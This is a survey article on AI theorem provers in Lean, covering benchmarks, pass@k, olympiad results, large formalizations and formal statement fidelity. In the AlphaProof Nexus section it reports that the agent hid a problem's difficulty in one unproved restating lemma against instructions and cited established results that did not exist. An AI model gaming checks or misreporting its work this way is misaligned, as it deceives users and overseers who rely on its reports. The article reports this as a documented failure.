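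With 32 attempts per problem, correction raised the 32B model's score on miniF2F from 88.1% to 90.4%, and the number of problems it solved on the harder PutnamBench from 43 to 57. Some of this gain could come from having more tries, so Lin and colleagues also had the model revise its proofs without seeing the error messages, and its score fell significantly. With five revisions and a longer context, the model reached 92.7% on miniF2F from 32 attempts, slightly above its score with 8,192 attempts and no revisions.

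The team also made training problems from failed proofs. The Lean tactic `extract_goal` turns an unsolved goal from such a proof into a separate theorem statement. The goal may be false, so the training set also includes its negation.

The Goedel model with 8 billion parameters solved 84.6% of miniF2F problems within 32 attempts each, beating DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which is about 80 times larger. But both Goedel models were first trained on proofs generated by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, so the result doesn't show that a small team could have done without the large model.

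### Building and reusing lemmas

In the outline above, `h1` exists only inside the theorem. If the attempt fails, any proof of `h1` is lost too, unless another program saves it. Seed-Prover, from July 2025, states such claims as separate lemmas before the main theorem. Lean can check each lemma on its own, and later attempts can use any that passed.

ByteDance ran the system at three levels of effort. The light setting makes 8 to 16 attempts at a proof and revises each up to 8 to 16 times, which takes an hour or two. This solved a 2022 olympiad problem that had otherwise required 8,192 attempts. The medium setting runs the same procedure on difficult lemmas as well as the theorem, and its proofs can exceed 1,000 lines.

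In the heavy setting, the model starts without a plan and proposes about 5,000 conjectures about the problem, for instance that an unknown function never takes the same value twice. It tries to prove or disprove each one. After some days it has several thousand proved facts, and it passes a few hundred of them to the medium setting. It favours lemmas that it proved in only a few of its attempts, because the final proof often depended on them.

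*Seed-Prover 1.5* (December 2025) describes a system that submits one lemma at a time, which is more than the single tactic AlphaProof submits but less than DeepSeek-Prover-V2's whole proof. It can also search Mathlib and run Python programs. During reinforcement learning, its success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while its average number of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10.

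For hard problems, ByteDance combined this prover with two other models. One writes a proof in prose, and the other turns the prose into a list of Lean lemmas with `sorry` in place of their proofs. The prover then tries to prove or disprove each lemma. If it can do neither, the same process breaks the lemma into smaller ones. If it disproves a lemma, the list goes back for revision.

Lean's check alone isn't enough to train the model that writes the lists, because Lean accepts any outline in which the lemmas imply the theorem, even if the lemmas are false. ByteDance therefore used language models to judge the lemmas, and rejected any list in which they found a false one. These models make mistakes, but that can only waste time, since Lean still checks the finished proof.

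Some developers now skip the special training and give a general-purpose model access to Lean. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, tested this on 423 tasks that involved writing programs and proving them correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of them with at most 50 model calls per task. Yao then added a search over several copies of the model's working session, which solved a wider range of medium-difficulty tasks with less text but did worse than a single uninterrupted session on the hardest ones. These results may not carry over to research mathematics, which differs from proving programs correct.

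### What pass@k measures

Most scores for these models are reported with the number of attempts allowed per problem. Pass@32 is the share of problems for which Lean accepts at least one of 32 attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 27% chance over 32 attempts and is almost certain to succeed within 1,024. With a 0.01% chance per attempt, the chance of success rises from 0.3% over 32 attempts to 56% over 8,192.

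Counting a problem as solved if any of many attempts succeeds is reasonable in Lean because the kernel can identify a correct proof with little compute. But generating the attempts does take significant compute, and comparing scores from different numbers of attempts can rank models in the wrong order. With 8,192 attempts each, the 7B version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored 82.0% on miniF2F and the first version of Kimina-Prover scored 80.7%. With only 1,024 attempts, the DeepSeek model scored 79.9%, which would place it slightly behind Kimina-Prover's 8,192-attempt score.

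Attempts by the same model can also become too similar. Lin and colleagues found that, late in training, their model's pass@1 kept rising while its pass@32 fell. They restored some variety by averaging the trained model's weights with those of the starting model.

Even at the same k, systems can do different amounts of work per attempt. An attempt by Goedel-Prover-V2 is one proof of up to 30,000 tokens, or 40,000 including revisions. An attempt by Seed-Prover 1.5 is a session of up to 64,000 tokens and 28 tool calls. Jiang and colleagues add that systems use different libraries and different human translations of the problems, so their results are not directly interchangeable.

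### Benchmark scores

The test half of miniF2F has 244 problems. In 2022 a search-based system called HyperTree Proof Search solved 41.0% of them, and by the end of 2024 HunyuanProver had reached 68.4%. The open models of 2025 scored higher. The scores in each column below come from the same number of attempts.

| Model (2025) | 32 attempts | 1,024 attempts | 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-Preview, 72B (April) | 68.9% | 77.9% | 80.7% |
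| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7B (April) | 75.6% | 79.9% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671B (April) | 82.4% | 86.6% | 88.9% |
| Kimina-Prover, 70B (summer) | 84.0% | 87.7% | – |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 8B (August) | 84.6% | 87.9% | 90.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B (August) | 88.1% | 91.8% | 92.2% |
| The same with correction | 90.4% | 92.6% | – |

Seed-Prover solved all but one of the benchmark's 244 problems in July 2025, mostly at its medium setting. Since then, the benchmark has left little room to measure improvement in the strongest systems.

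PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam problems, took about five months longer to approach that point. Its size varies in the table because its maintainers kept adding problems. An H20-day is one day's use of an Nvidia H20 chip.

| System | Date | Budget per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671B | April 2025 | 1,024 attempts | 49 of 658 |
| Seed-Prover, medium | July 2025 | 18 H20-days | 331 of 657 |
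| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B with correction | August 2025 | 184 attempts | 86 of 644 |
| AlphaProof | November 2025 | 500 TPU-days | 56.1% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | December 2025 | 10 H20-days | 580 of 660 (87.9%) |

Seed-Prover 1.5 is well ahead of every other system in ByteDance's December 2025 comparison, which also includes Hilbert at 70.0% and Aleph Prover at 75.8%. The large gap between Seed-Prover and the open models is partly due to money. Goedel-Prover-V2 had a far smaller budget, as Lin and colleagues themselves note about the comparison.

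Solutions to most PutnamBench problems have long been public and may be in the models' training data. The December 2025 Putnam contest is a cleaner test. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of its 12 problems within nine hours, using up to 40 H20 GPU-days of compute per problem.

Scores drop on more advanced material. FATE-H has 100 algebra problems at the level of honours and graduate courses, and FATE-X has 100 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams or above. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 80 problems in FATE-H and 33 in FATE-X, while Goedel-Prover-V2, with 64 attempts, solved two in FATE-H and none in FATE-X. The *Seed-Prover 1.5* paper attributes part of the remaining difficulty to gaps in Mathlib. Seed-Prover 1.5 also solved 48% of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, but ByteDance found many faulty formal statements in that set and gave the figure only for reference.

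### The 2025 olympiad

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, solving five of the six problems perfectly was enough for a gold medal. Aristotle and Seed-Prover each produced machine-checked solutions to five. Seed-Prover had four by the organizers' deadline of 18 July and finished the proof of Problem 1 afterwards. Neither solved Problem 6, which many considered the hardest.

Like AlphaProof, Aristotle searches one tactic at a time, but its model is far larger, with more than 200 billion parameters. The model can write out reasoning in prose before choosing a tactic, and it leaves comments in the proof that it can use later. When two routes lead to the same proof state, the search merges them to avoid repeating work.

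The search is part of a larger loop in which a language model writes a prose proof, breaks it into lemmas, and translates their statements into Lean. The search then tries to prove the lemmas and uses those it proves as steps towards the theorem. If the theorem remains unproved, the language model gets a list of the lemmas that were proved and writes new ones to fill the gaps. Aristotle also trains on its own attempts between rounds.

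The prose drafts in this process can be useful even when they contain errors. In a draft for Problem 4, sequences that always decrease were confused with sequences that decrease at some point. Aristotle kept the main idea and repaired the argument while formalizing it. Problem 1 concerns lines through a triangle of points, and a typical solution uses the fact that a line crosses at most two sides of a triangle. This is obvious from a picture but awkward to prove in Lean, and Aristotle found an algebraic argument about permutations instead.

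Both systems handled the geometry problem outside Lean, with dedicated programs. Seed-Prover's program took two seconds. As with AlphaProof the year before, people translated the problems and language models suggested the answers.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reached gold level that year, with proofs in ordinary prose. OpenAI used a general-purpose reasoning model, and Google DeepMind used a version of Gemini tuned for mathematics. Neither model needed a formal statement or a proof in Lean, but human judges had to read the solutions to check them. Harmonic argues that checking a complicated prose proof can be almost as hard as writing one. But *Seed-Prover 1.5* concedes that prose provers were still more capable and efficient than formal ones at the end of 2025, and ByteDance's own system relied on a prose prover to plan its proofs.

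### A prover that others can rebuild

Public weights let people run a model but not repeat its training. The open provers above also start from large language models whose original training text is undisclosed, so outsiders cannot check whether it contained the benchmark problems. Kripner and Straka built NanoProof, a small prover in the style of AlphaProof, and released its weights, data and training code, along with the software that connects it to Lean.

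NanoProof's developers trained it from scratch on 10 billion tokens of mathematical text and about 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib. Reinforcement learning then took 45 hours on one machine with eight GPUs and two more machines that ran Lean. The prover solved 50.8% of miniF2F with 16 attempts per problem and 512 simulations per attempt. The developers estimate that it used about 90 times less computing than HyperTree Proof Search, which it outscored, and more than 10,000 times less than AlphaProof. Some of these estimates are rough because other teams did not disclose their hardware use.

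Waste in the search matters when the budget is this small. In one typical run, 18% of the valid tactics led back to a goal that the prover was already trying to prove, and the search now discards them. At 32% of the proof states, the network proposed the same tactic more than once. Forcing more variety in the first token of each tactic added 2 percentage points when the search had only 16 simulations.

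NanoProof is far weaker than Goedel-Prover-V2 and can't yet handle olympiad or Putnam problems. Kripner and Straka present it as a tool for studying whether a small model with a good search can match a large language model that uses the same amount of computing, a question that closed systems leave open.

### Definitions outside Mathlib

Nearly all of these benchmarks and most of the training data use Mathlib's definitions, but researchers often need definitions that no library contains. *TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether provers can work with such definitions. It takes 150 exercises from the Lean companion to Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I*, which builds numbers, limits and other basic objects from scratch. Each exercise also has a second version that uses Mathlib's definitions, and people experienced in Lean checked that the two versions matched. The specialized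 provers had 128 attempts at each exercise, and the general-purpose models had 8.

| Model | Attempts | Tao's definitions | Mathlib's definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover, 8B | 128 | 22.0% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7B | 128 | 41.3% | 69.3% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 8B | 128 | 37.3% | 70.7% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | 128 | 49.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 52.0% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 46.0% | 60.7% |
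| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 47.3% | 70.0% |

The specialized provers scored about 26 percentage points lower on average on Tao's versions than on the Mathlib versions. They did equally well on both versions of exercises that needed no new definitions, but when an exercise needed ten or more, they solved 53% of the Mathlib versions and only 6% of Tao's. The general-purpose models' scores dropped less, and GPT-5.1 had the best score on Tao's versions despite having far fewer attempts.

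Taylor and colleagues conclude that the provers generalize poorly to unfamiliar definitions, but part of the drop in performance may come from the longer proofs those definitions require. One exercise asks for a proof by induction that runs downwards from n. With Mathlib's natural numbers, Goedel-Prover-V2 could use ready-made facts about order and addition, and it succeeded in 64 of 128 attempts. With Tao's numbers, the statement means the same thing, but the prover had to prove those basic facts first, and it never succeeded. The test also limited each attempt to about 8,000 tokens of reasoning, well below the 30,000 that Goedel-Prover-V2 had in its own evaluation, and such a limit affects long proofs most.

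Larger systems had already done better on similar material. Harmonic gave Aristotle several chapters of the same textbook in 2025. Aristotle found counterexamples to four exercises that were false as written and proved all the others it was given. Harmonic says that training the model between attempts helped it with new definitions, because it can learn from its first proofs how to combine the few basic facts available. Seed-Prover solved 81.8% of miniCTX-v2, a benchmark drawn from real formalization projects with their own definitions. The public models tested in TaoBench had neither extra training on the new definitions nor a store of proved lemmas to build on.

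## From olympiad problems to research results

Olympiad contestants know that every problem has a solution that someone can find within a few hours, but an open conjecture may be false, or its shortest proof may run to hundreds of pages. Mathlib may also lack the definitions that the proof needs.

Many of the first open problems that AI systems settled came from an online catalogue of more than 1,200 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro wrote prose proofs for several of them, and Harmonic's Aristotle translated these into Lean, as Liu recounts in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Mathematicians generally regard these problems as relatively easy. One, #397, turned out to be from the 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. Others, such as #728, were still open but were minor and could be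 solved with known methods.

### Two routes to a formal proof

A system can search for a proof in Lean from the start, as AlphaProof does, and use Lean's responses to guide the search. It can also find an argument in prose first and then translate it into Lean, a step called autoformalization. In both approaches, general-purpose language models have largely replaced specially trained provers. According to a news item from Aarhus University, the strongest systems, formal and informal, are now typically agents built on general models such as GPT Pro and Gemini Pro.

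The routes leave people with different things to read. When a search in Lean finds a proof, an expert has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended one, and can then accept the theorem without reading the proof. Anyone who wants to know why the theorem holds must work out the argument from the code, unless the system also wrote a summary.

The prose route produces a text that a mathematician can read, but Lean checks only the Lean version. The translation may fix a mistake that remains in the prose, as happened with Aristotle's draft for Problem 4 of the 2025 olympiad. An expert still has to check the formal statement, and anyone who relies on the prose has to read that critically too. Without a Lean version, readers have to do all the checking. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, about half of them unverified. Within days it had withdrawn three over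 a sign error and revised fourteen, according to Liu.

Erdős problem #1051, from 1980, is a small-scale example of the prose route. It asks whether the sum of all the fractions 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁) must be irrational when the whole numbers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on grow extremely fast. Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that writes and revises proofs in prose, solved the main case without human help. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes how a separate system then translated the resulting research paper into 111 Lean lemmas and theorems. The same system formalized a second paper, on three more Erdős problems.

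### AlphaProof Nexus

Google DeepMind tested the direct route on a large scale with AlphaProof Nexus, which Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) describe in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. The user supplies a Lean file with a statement and `sorry` in place of the proof, and marks the parts that the system may change. These can include a value inside the statement, such as whether the conjecture is true or false, so the system can settle a yes-or-no question without being given the answer.

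The basic version runs several copies of an agent, which don't communicate with each other. In each copy, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons in prose, edits the file and gets Lean's error messages back. If a `sorry` remains at the end of a session, the model adds a comment to the file about what it has learned, and the next session starts from that file.

The full version adds two components. The model can send a single goal to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. The agents also share a pool of unfinished proofs. Lean can't measure how close an unfinished proof is to success, so a cheaper model compares them for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system turns these comparisons into Elo ratings, like those of chess players, and uses them to choose which proofs the agents work on next.

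Erdős problem #125 shows what the full version can do. Let A be the set of whole numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and let B be the corresponding set for base 4. The problem asks whether the sums of a member of A and a member of B have positive lower density, meaning that their share of the numbers up to N stays above some fixed positive level for all large N. Counting suggests that they might, because up to a large number N, A has roughly N^0.63 members and B has roughly N^0.5, giving about N^1.13 pairs, more than enough to reach every number.

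But the sums leave gaps wherever a power of 3 is close to a power of 4. For example, 3⁵ is 243 and 4⁴ is 256. The largest member of A below 243 is 121, and the largest member of B below 256 is 85, so two such members add up to at most 206. Any sum that uses a larger member of A or B is at least 243. So no number from 207 to 242 is a sum. Powers of 3 and 4 repeatedly come close to each other, and the agent's proof uses these close pairs to thin out the set step by step until its lower density is zero.

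In the run that Tsoukalas and colleagues publish, the agent first split the problem into four lemmas. AlphaProof proved three of them, but the fourth contained nearly all the difficulty. The agent then added two smaller lemmas, one stating that suitable powers of 3 and 4 exist and the other stating that gaps appear there. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved everything.

The team ran the full version on all 353 Erdős statements then available in Lean in Formal Conjectures, an open collection, with up to 3,000 sessions for each. The system solved nine, or 2.5%. The team's experts checked each formal statement after the system solved it. The nine results fall under seven numbered problems, because two problems have two parts each. Two of the nine are variants of the listed problem, and one of those variants did not come from Erdős. The most notable results are the two parts of problem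 #12, which had been open for 56 years and studied in several earlier papers.

A second test used conjectures recorded in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Gemini translated 492 of them into Lean. To catch bad translations, the team required the agent to first prove that each formal definition gave the correct opening terms of its sequence. The agent proved 44 conjectures that, on manual review, were correctly formalized and had no earlier proof. The paper likewise presents all nine Erdős results as solutions to open problems.

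Each solved Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars in computing. This figure excludes the search over the 344 problems the system failed to solve, which Tsoukalas and colleagues call a significant investment in itself.

After the main run, the team tried simpler versions of the system on the nine solved problems, and the basic agent solved all of them. The paper compares costs in detail for six. The full version was two to five times cheaper than the basic agent on #125 and #138, but about twice as expensive on the other four. AlphaProof on its own solved none of the nine, and neither did the basic agent when it used smaller Gemini models. The general model's strength therefore mattered more than the system built around it. The comparison somewhat favours the basic agent, since the team tried it only on problems the main run had already solved. The prover in *h1* (2026) also failed on #125,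 where all its attempts ran into Lean timeouts.

The failures show why a prose proof from the same model would be hard to trust. The agent often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the target in slightly different words, even when the prompt told it not to. Elsewhere it left lemmas unproved, claiming they were established results, but the team found that these results did not exist. A busy referee might miss either flaw in a prose proof, but in Lean both leave a `sorry`, so the proof doesn't count as complete.

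Most of the system's successes were in combinatorics, number theory and convex optimization, where Mathlib is mature and problems often split into manageable parts. The team also used the system alongside mathematicians, including on Problem #57 from the mathematician Ben Green's well-known list, which asks whether two families of functions are the same. The agent solved it for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. Numerical experiments then suggested a counterexample, the researchers wrote the claim in Lean, and the agent proved it.

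### A general model in a simple loop

*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each part of a theorem-proving agent contributes. Its agent, AxProverBase, uses a general-purpose model with no additional training. The agent prompts the model for a proof, compiles it and sends back any errors for another try. If the proof compiles, a second model checks that the theorem's statement is unchanged and looks for tricks that could make incomplete code pass.

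Requena and colleagues made the comparison on 100 randomly chosen PutnamBench problems, using Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic. When the model wrote each proof in one go, more independent attempts helped with the easier theorems but rarely with the hardest. Letting it revise its previous attempt in response to the errors Lean reported gave the largest improvement of any component. They say this alone is enough to beat many provers that are more complex.

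The model still tended to repeat old mistakes, because it was given only its latest attempt. The next largest gain came from adding a memory. Notes that the model wrote for itself worked better than a record of its last five attempts. With the notes, it proved 7% more theorems on average, at 20% lower total cost. Tools for searching Mathlib and the web also helped, but less. Stronger models gained the most from this setup.

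An untrained agent is also easier to keep up to date. Lean and Mathlib change often, and a prover trained on one version can soon become hard to use. A developer can update a simple agent by replacing the general model inside it.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages that drew on decades of earlier research. In August 2026 agents running Claude, Anthropic's language model, translated a proof of the theorem into Lean, and Anthropic announced the result on 4 September. Because the theorem had already been proved, the project tested only the translation half of the prose route, but on a much larger scale than any earlier translation.

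The agents followed Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's simplified account of Wiles's argument. It assumes that a solution exists and uses it to build an elliptic curve (a curve given by a certain kind of cubic equation) called the Frey curve. A theorem of Barry Mazur shows that a set of symmetries attached to this curve can't be broken into simpler pieces. Wiles's argument shows that the curve comes from a modular form, a highly symmetric function. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then implies that there is a modular form of weight 2 and level 2, a very restricted type. No such form exists, so there is no solution.

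The agents' first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, they soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The team then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng and his collaborators built. Peng is an Anthropic researcher who also leads a group at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab he belongs to, describes the platform's main idea as one tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs, on which people and agents can work in parallel.

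Each statement in the tree is a "card". Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives a day-by-day account of the run, in which a card typically went through four steps:

1. An agent wrote a Lean statement that the proof would need.
2. Other agents checked that the statement was true as written.
3. An agent proved it, often by assuming further statements, which became new cards below it.
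4. Once every card below it had a proof, the platform marked it as proved.

The second step matters because an agent can use a false card to prove the card above it, but nobody can prove the false card, so the branch stays open. The agents caught several false statements this way. On the ninth day, they found one at 10:10 a.m., corrected it, and proved the whole branch by 12:54. On the last day, one reviewing agent passed a false lemma after arguing that a certain case worked. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample before anyone tried to write a proof.

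The tree let dozens of agents work at once without keeping track of the whole project. They had proved about 2,100 theorems on the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. Their estimates of the remaining work were often far too high. One agent expected a step about modular forms to take weeks, but it took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part in another form. The last open card closed at 10 p.m. on 17 August, and the cards above it closed within seconds. By then the agents had produced about six billion tokens.

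People wrote no mathematics during the run, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. They occasionally set priorities, with messages such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority", and offered encouragement. But the agents had a great deal of human work to draw on, including the published proofs, Mathlib, and 106 files that they adapted from two earlier projects, one led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London. Buzzard's project is also formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, by a more modern route and in code that other people can read and reuse. It is funded until 2029.

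The platform had checked each card separately, so the team recompiled everything outside the platform and combined the 29,511 theorems into a single Lean project. The final theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

A mathematician who wants to follow the argument can read the 154-page text by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor. The Lean files would be little help. Anthropic published them without comments because the agents' notes mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. But the files make the theorem more certain than the printed proofs could, and Buzzard calls the result "a big step towards automatic formalization of the modern mathematical literature".

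Smaller projects no longer need a laboratory's resources. In a three-day experiment, Anthropic researchers used agents on three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

### Blowup in the Navier–Stokes equations

Four days after the Fermat announcement, OpenAI released a new theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations in both prose and Lean. The equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians had wanted to know since the 1930s whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000.

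OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves the following. For every viscosity ν > 0 there are a smooth force f, a smooth velocity u and a smooth pressure p, defined for times 0 ≤ t < 1 in the case of u and p, with

```
∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f
∇ · u = 0
u = 0 at time t = 0
```

The first equation is Newton's second law for a fluid, and the second is the condition that the fluid can't be compressed. The force acts only within a bounded region and for a limited time, and u and p also vanish outside a bounded region. The kinetic energy stays bounded, but the greatest speed grows without bound as t approaches 1. Therefore, with this force and a fluid initially at rest, no smooth solution with bounded energy can last for all time.

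This is statement (C) of the four alternatives in the Clay Institute's official description of the problem. The paper also proves (D), the corresponding statement for a fluid in a space that repeats periodically. Neither result settles whether a fluid can break down with no outside force. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge posted a proof of that case on 20 November, with a Lean library of about 600,000 lines, but Liu notes that they have not released its numerical part.

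It is easy to make some force produce a breakdown. One can pick any incompressible flow, put it into the left-hand side of the first equation and call the result f. The difficulty is to choose a flow that breaks down while f stays smooth. OpenAI's flow is a vortex that narrows as it spins faster. If τ is the time left before the breakdown, the core's radius shrinks like τ^(1/2), its height like τ^(1/2−h) and its speed grows like τ^(−1/2−h), where h is a fixed number below 1/100. The energy of the core is proportional to its volume times the square of the speed:

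```
τ^(3/2 − h) · τ^(−1 − 2h) = τ^(1/2 − 3h)
```

This tends to zero, so the speed can grow without limit while the energy does not. When h is close to zero and τ drops from 1 to one millionth, the vortex becomes about a thousand times narrower and faster, and keeps about a thousandth of its energy.

Around the edge of the vortex, however, the equations do not balance, and the force needed to correct this would become infinite. The proof adds rapidly oscillating pulses there, which carry just the momentum needed to cancel the infinite part. After further corrections, the force is smooth even at the moment of breakdown.

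Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's proof relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Spain. They had built breakdowns from an infinite cascade of layers, each a well-behaved solution. By 2023 they had used this method on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and they also applied it to Navier–Stokes. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth enough for the prize problem. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the prize problem, calls them the heroes of the story. The survey of earlier work in OpenAI's paper doesn't mention either of them, though it cites other constructions that the proof resembles, including a method for producing a required stress from oscillations in the Euler equations.

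OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the agents found the proof. On 1 September the company heard rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems, and set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. Researchers split the agents into groups, assigning some to prove that solutions stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. As a warm-up, nearly 100 agents worked on the Euler equations and, in about 50 hours, found a breakdown without any outside force. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler result. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

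The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished 88 hours after the start. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens, more than 20 times as many as the Fermat project. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. People chose the problem and directed the effort between rounds, and the agents came up with the argument.

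GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model than the one that found the proof, then produced and checked the Lean version in another 17 hours. The Lean version has about 230,000 lines, while the prose proof has about 165 pages. OpenAI's repository *NavierStokesAndEuler* contains Lean proofs of alternatives (C) and (D) and of the Euler result. Critics have disputed whether the formal statement matches the prose. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, was struck that OpenAI could publish both versions at the same time, when writing formal proofs had until very recently been "excruciatingly tedious".

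### Why the proofs grow so long

Except for the Navier–Stokes results and the Riemann hypothesis, the counts below are from Hales.

| Formal proof or library | Written by | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with a force | AI | 230,000 |
| Kepler conjecture | People | 500,000 |
| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions | AI | 500,000, later cut to 200,000 |
| Navier–Stokes, without a force | AI and people | 600,000 |
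| Mathlib | Mostly people | 2.5 million |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | AI | 13 million |
| Riemann hypothesis | AI | 17 million |

Line counts are a rough measure, especially across proof assistants (people wrote the Kepler proof in HOL Light and Isabelle). Still, the proof about forced Navier–Stokes is shorter than the Kepler proof, so AI authorship alone doesn't make a proof millions of lines long.

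The work of formalizing a proof depends heavily on how much of the background Mathlib already contains. Wiles could cite the literature for his tools, but the agents had to build whatever Mathlib lacked, including modular curves, Galois representations and Hecke algebras, each of which has a large theory of its own. To keep the work to a minimum, they proved Mazur's, Ribet's and the other deep theorems only in the special cases that the argument uses.

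The way the agents divided the work added many more lines. An agent proving one card usually did not use the helper lemmas in other cards' files, and often wrote its own copy. About a fifth of the lines in the proof files are word-for-word copies of declarations elsewhere in the project, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. The system also put a standard block of settings at the top of each file so that changes elsewhere would not break the proof. Without these blocks and other generated boilerplate, the 13 million lines shrink to about 10.5 million. The failed early attempts account for about 7% of the remaining lines, according to Anthropic.

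Without the boilerplate and the copies, nearly 8 million lines would remain, three times the size of Mathlib, so most of the length is in the proofs themselves. The files contain 29,511 main theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas. Excluding the boilerplate, they average about 19 lines per theorem or lemma. Mathlib averages about 8 lines per theorem, even counting its definitions.

Mathlib's contributors have reason to be brief, because other people must review and maintain their code and a general lemma saves work for everyone who needs it later. The proofs by Claude's agents only had to pass Lean's checks. The Kepler team produced about 25,000 lines per work-year, so a shorter argument could save them months. The agents averaged over a million lines a day, so looking for a shorter proof would often have taken longer than writing out the one they had.

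## Does the formal statement say what was meant?

People wrote only one line of the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement itself. If that line had been wrong, the agents would have produced 13 million lines in support of something else. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, Kevin Buzzard shows how easily this can happen. Slightly rewritten, his example is:

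```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 2 < n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean compiles it, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0. One counterexample is x = y = z = 0 with n = 3, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Another is x = 0 and y = z = 1, with any exponent. Adding the assumption that x, y and z are positive repairs the statement.

When Lean compiles a definition like this, it checks only that the definition is well-typed. Since the statement is false, a correct kernel will reject any attempted proof of it. A prover that also attempts disproofs, as AlphaProof does, would probably refute it at once, revealing the mistake.

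Mistakes that make a statement too easy are more dangerous. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose the person formalizing it forgets to require that the second number is prime:

```
∀ n > 2, Even n → ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ p + q = n
```

Now 2 and n − 2 always work. The kernel would accept a very short proof, and a careless reader might think someone had proved Goldbach's conjecture. Naskręcki (2026) warns in *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* that a green checkmark "can still certify the wrong theorem".

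Statement fidelity means that a formal statement has the same meaning as the informal theorem. The kernel can't check this because its input doesn't include the informal theorem. Someone who knows what the theorem should mean has to read the formal statement, including its assumptions. Lee explains in *(auto)formalization, but why* (2026) that a checked proof establishes its conclusion only under those assumptions. For example, if a formal theorem takes an unproved result as a hypothesis, Lean has checked only that the conclusion follows from that result.

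### The definitions behind a statement

Buzzard thinks this reading is usually easy for a mathematician who knows Lean. For example, one of the results OpenAI released in October 2026, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, states that the Riemann zeta function and its relatives, the Dirichlet L-functions, have no zeros with real part above 7/8. The formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for rigging, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

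Other statements need definitions that Mathlib lacks. An auditor must then read each new definition and the definitions it relies on, down to those already in Mathlib. The auditor can skip the proofs, but the definitions alone can be very long. In November 2026, for example, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize Problem about shapes defined by polynomial equations, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, Buzzard reports. All of this code was needed just to state the conjecture. Mathlib lacked, among other things, the cycle class map, which links these shapes to their topology.

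The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the groups from which every finite group is built. The statement is in a file in Tau Ceti, a library written by AI systems, and that file imports over 250,000 lines from more than 900 other Tau Ceti files. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups, the 26 groups that belong to none of the list's infinite families. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

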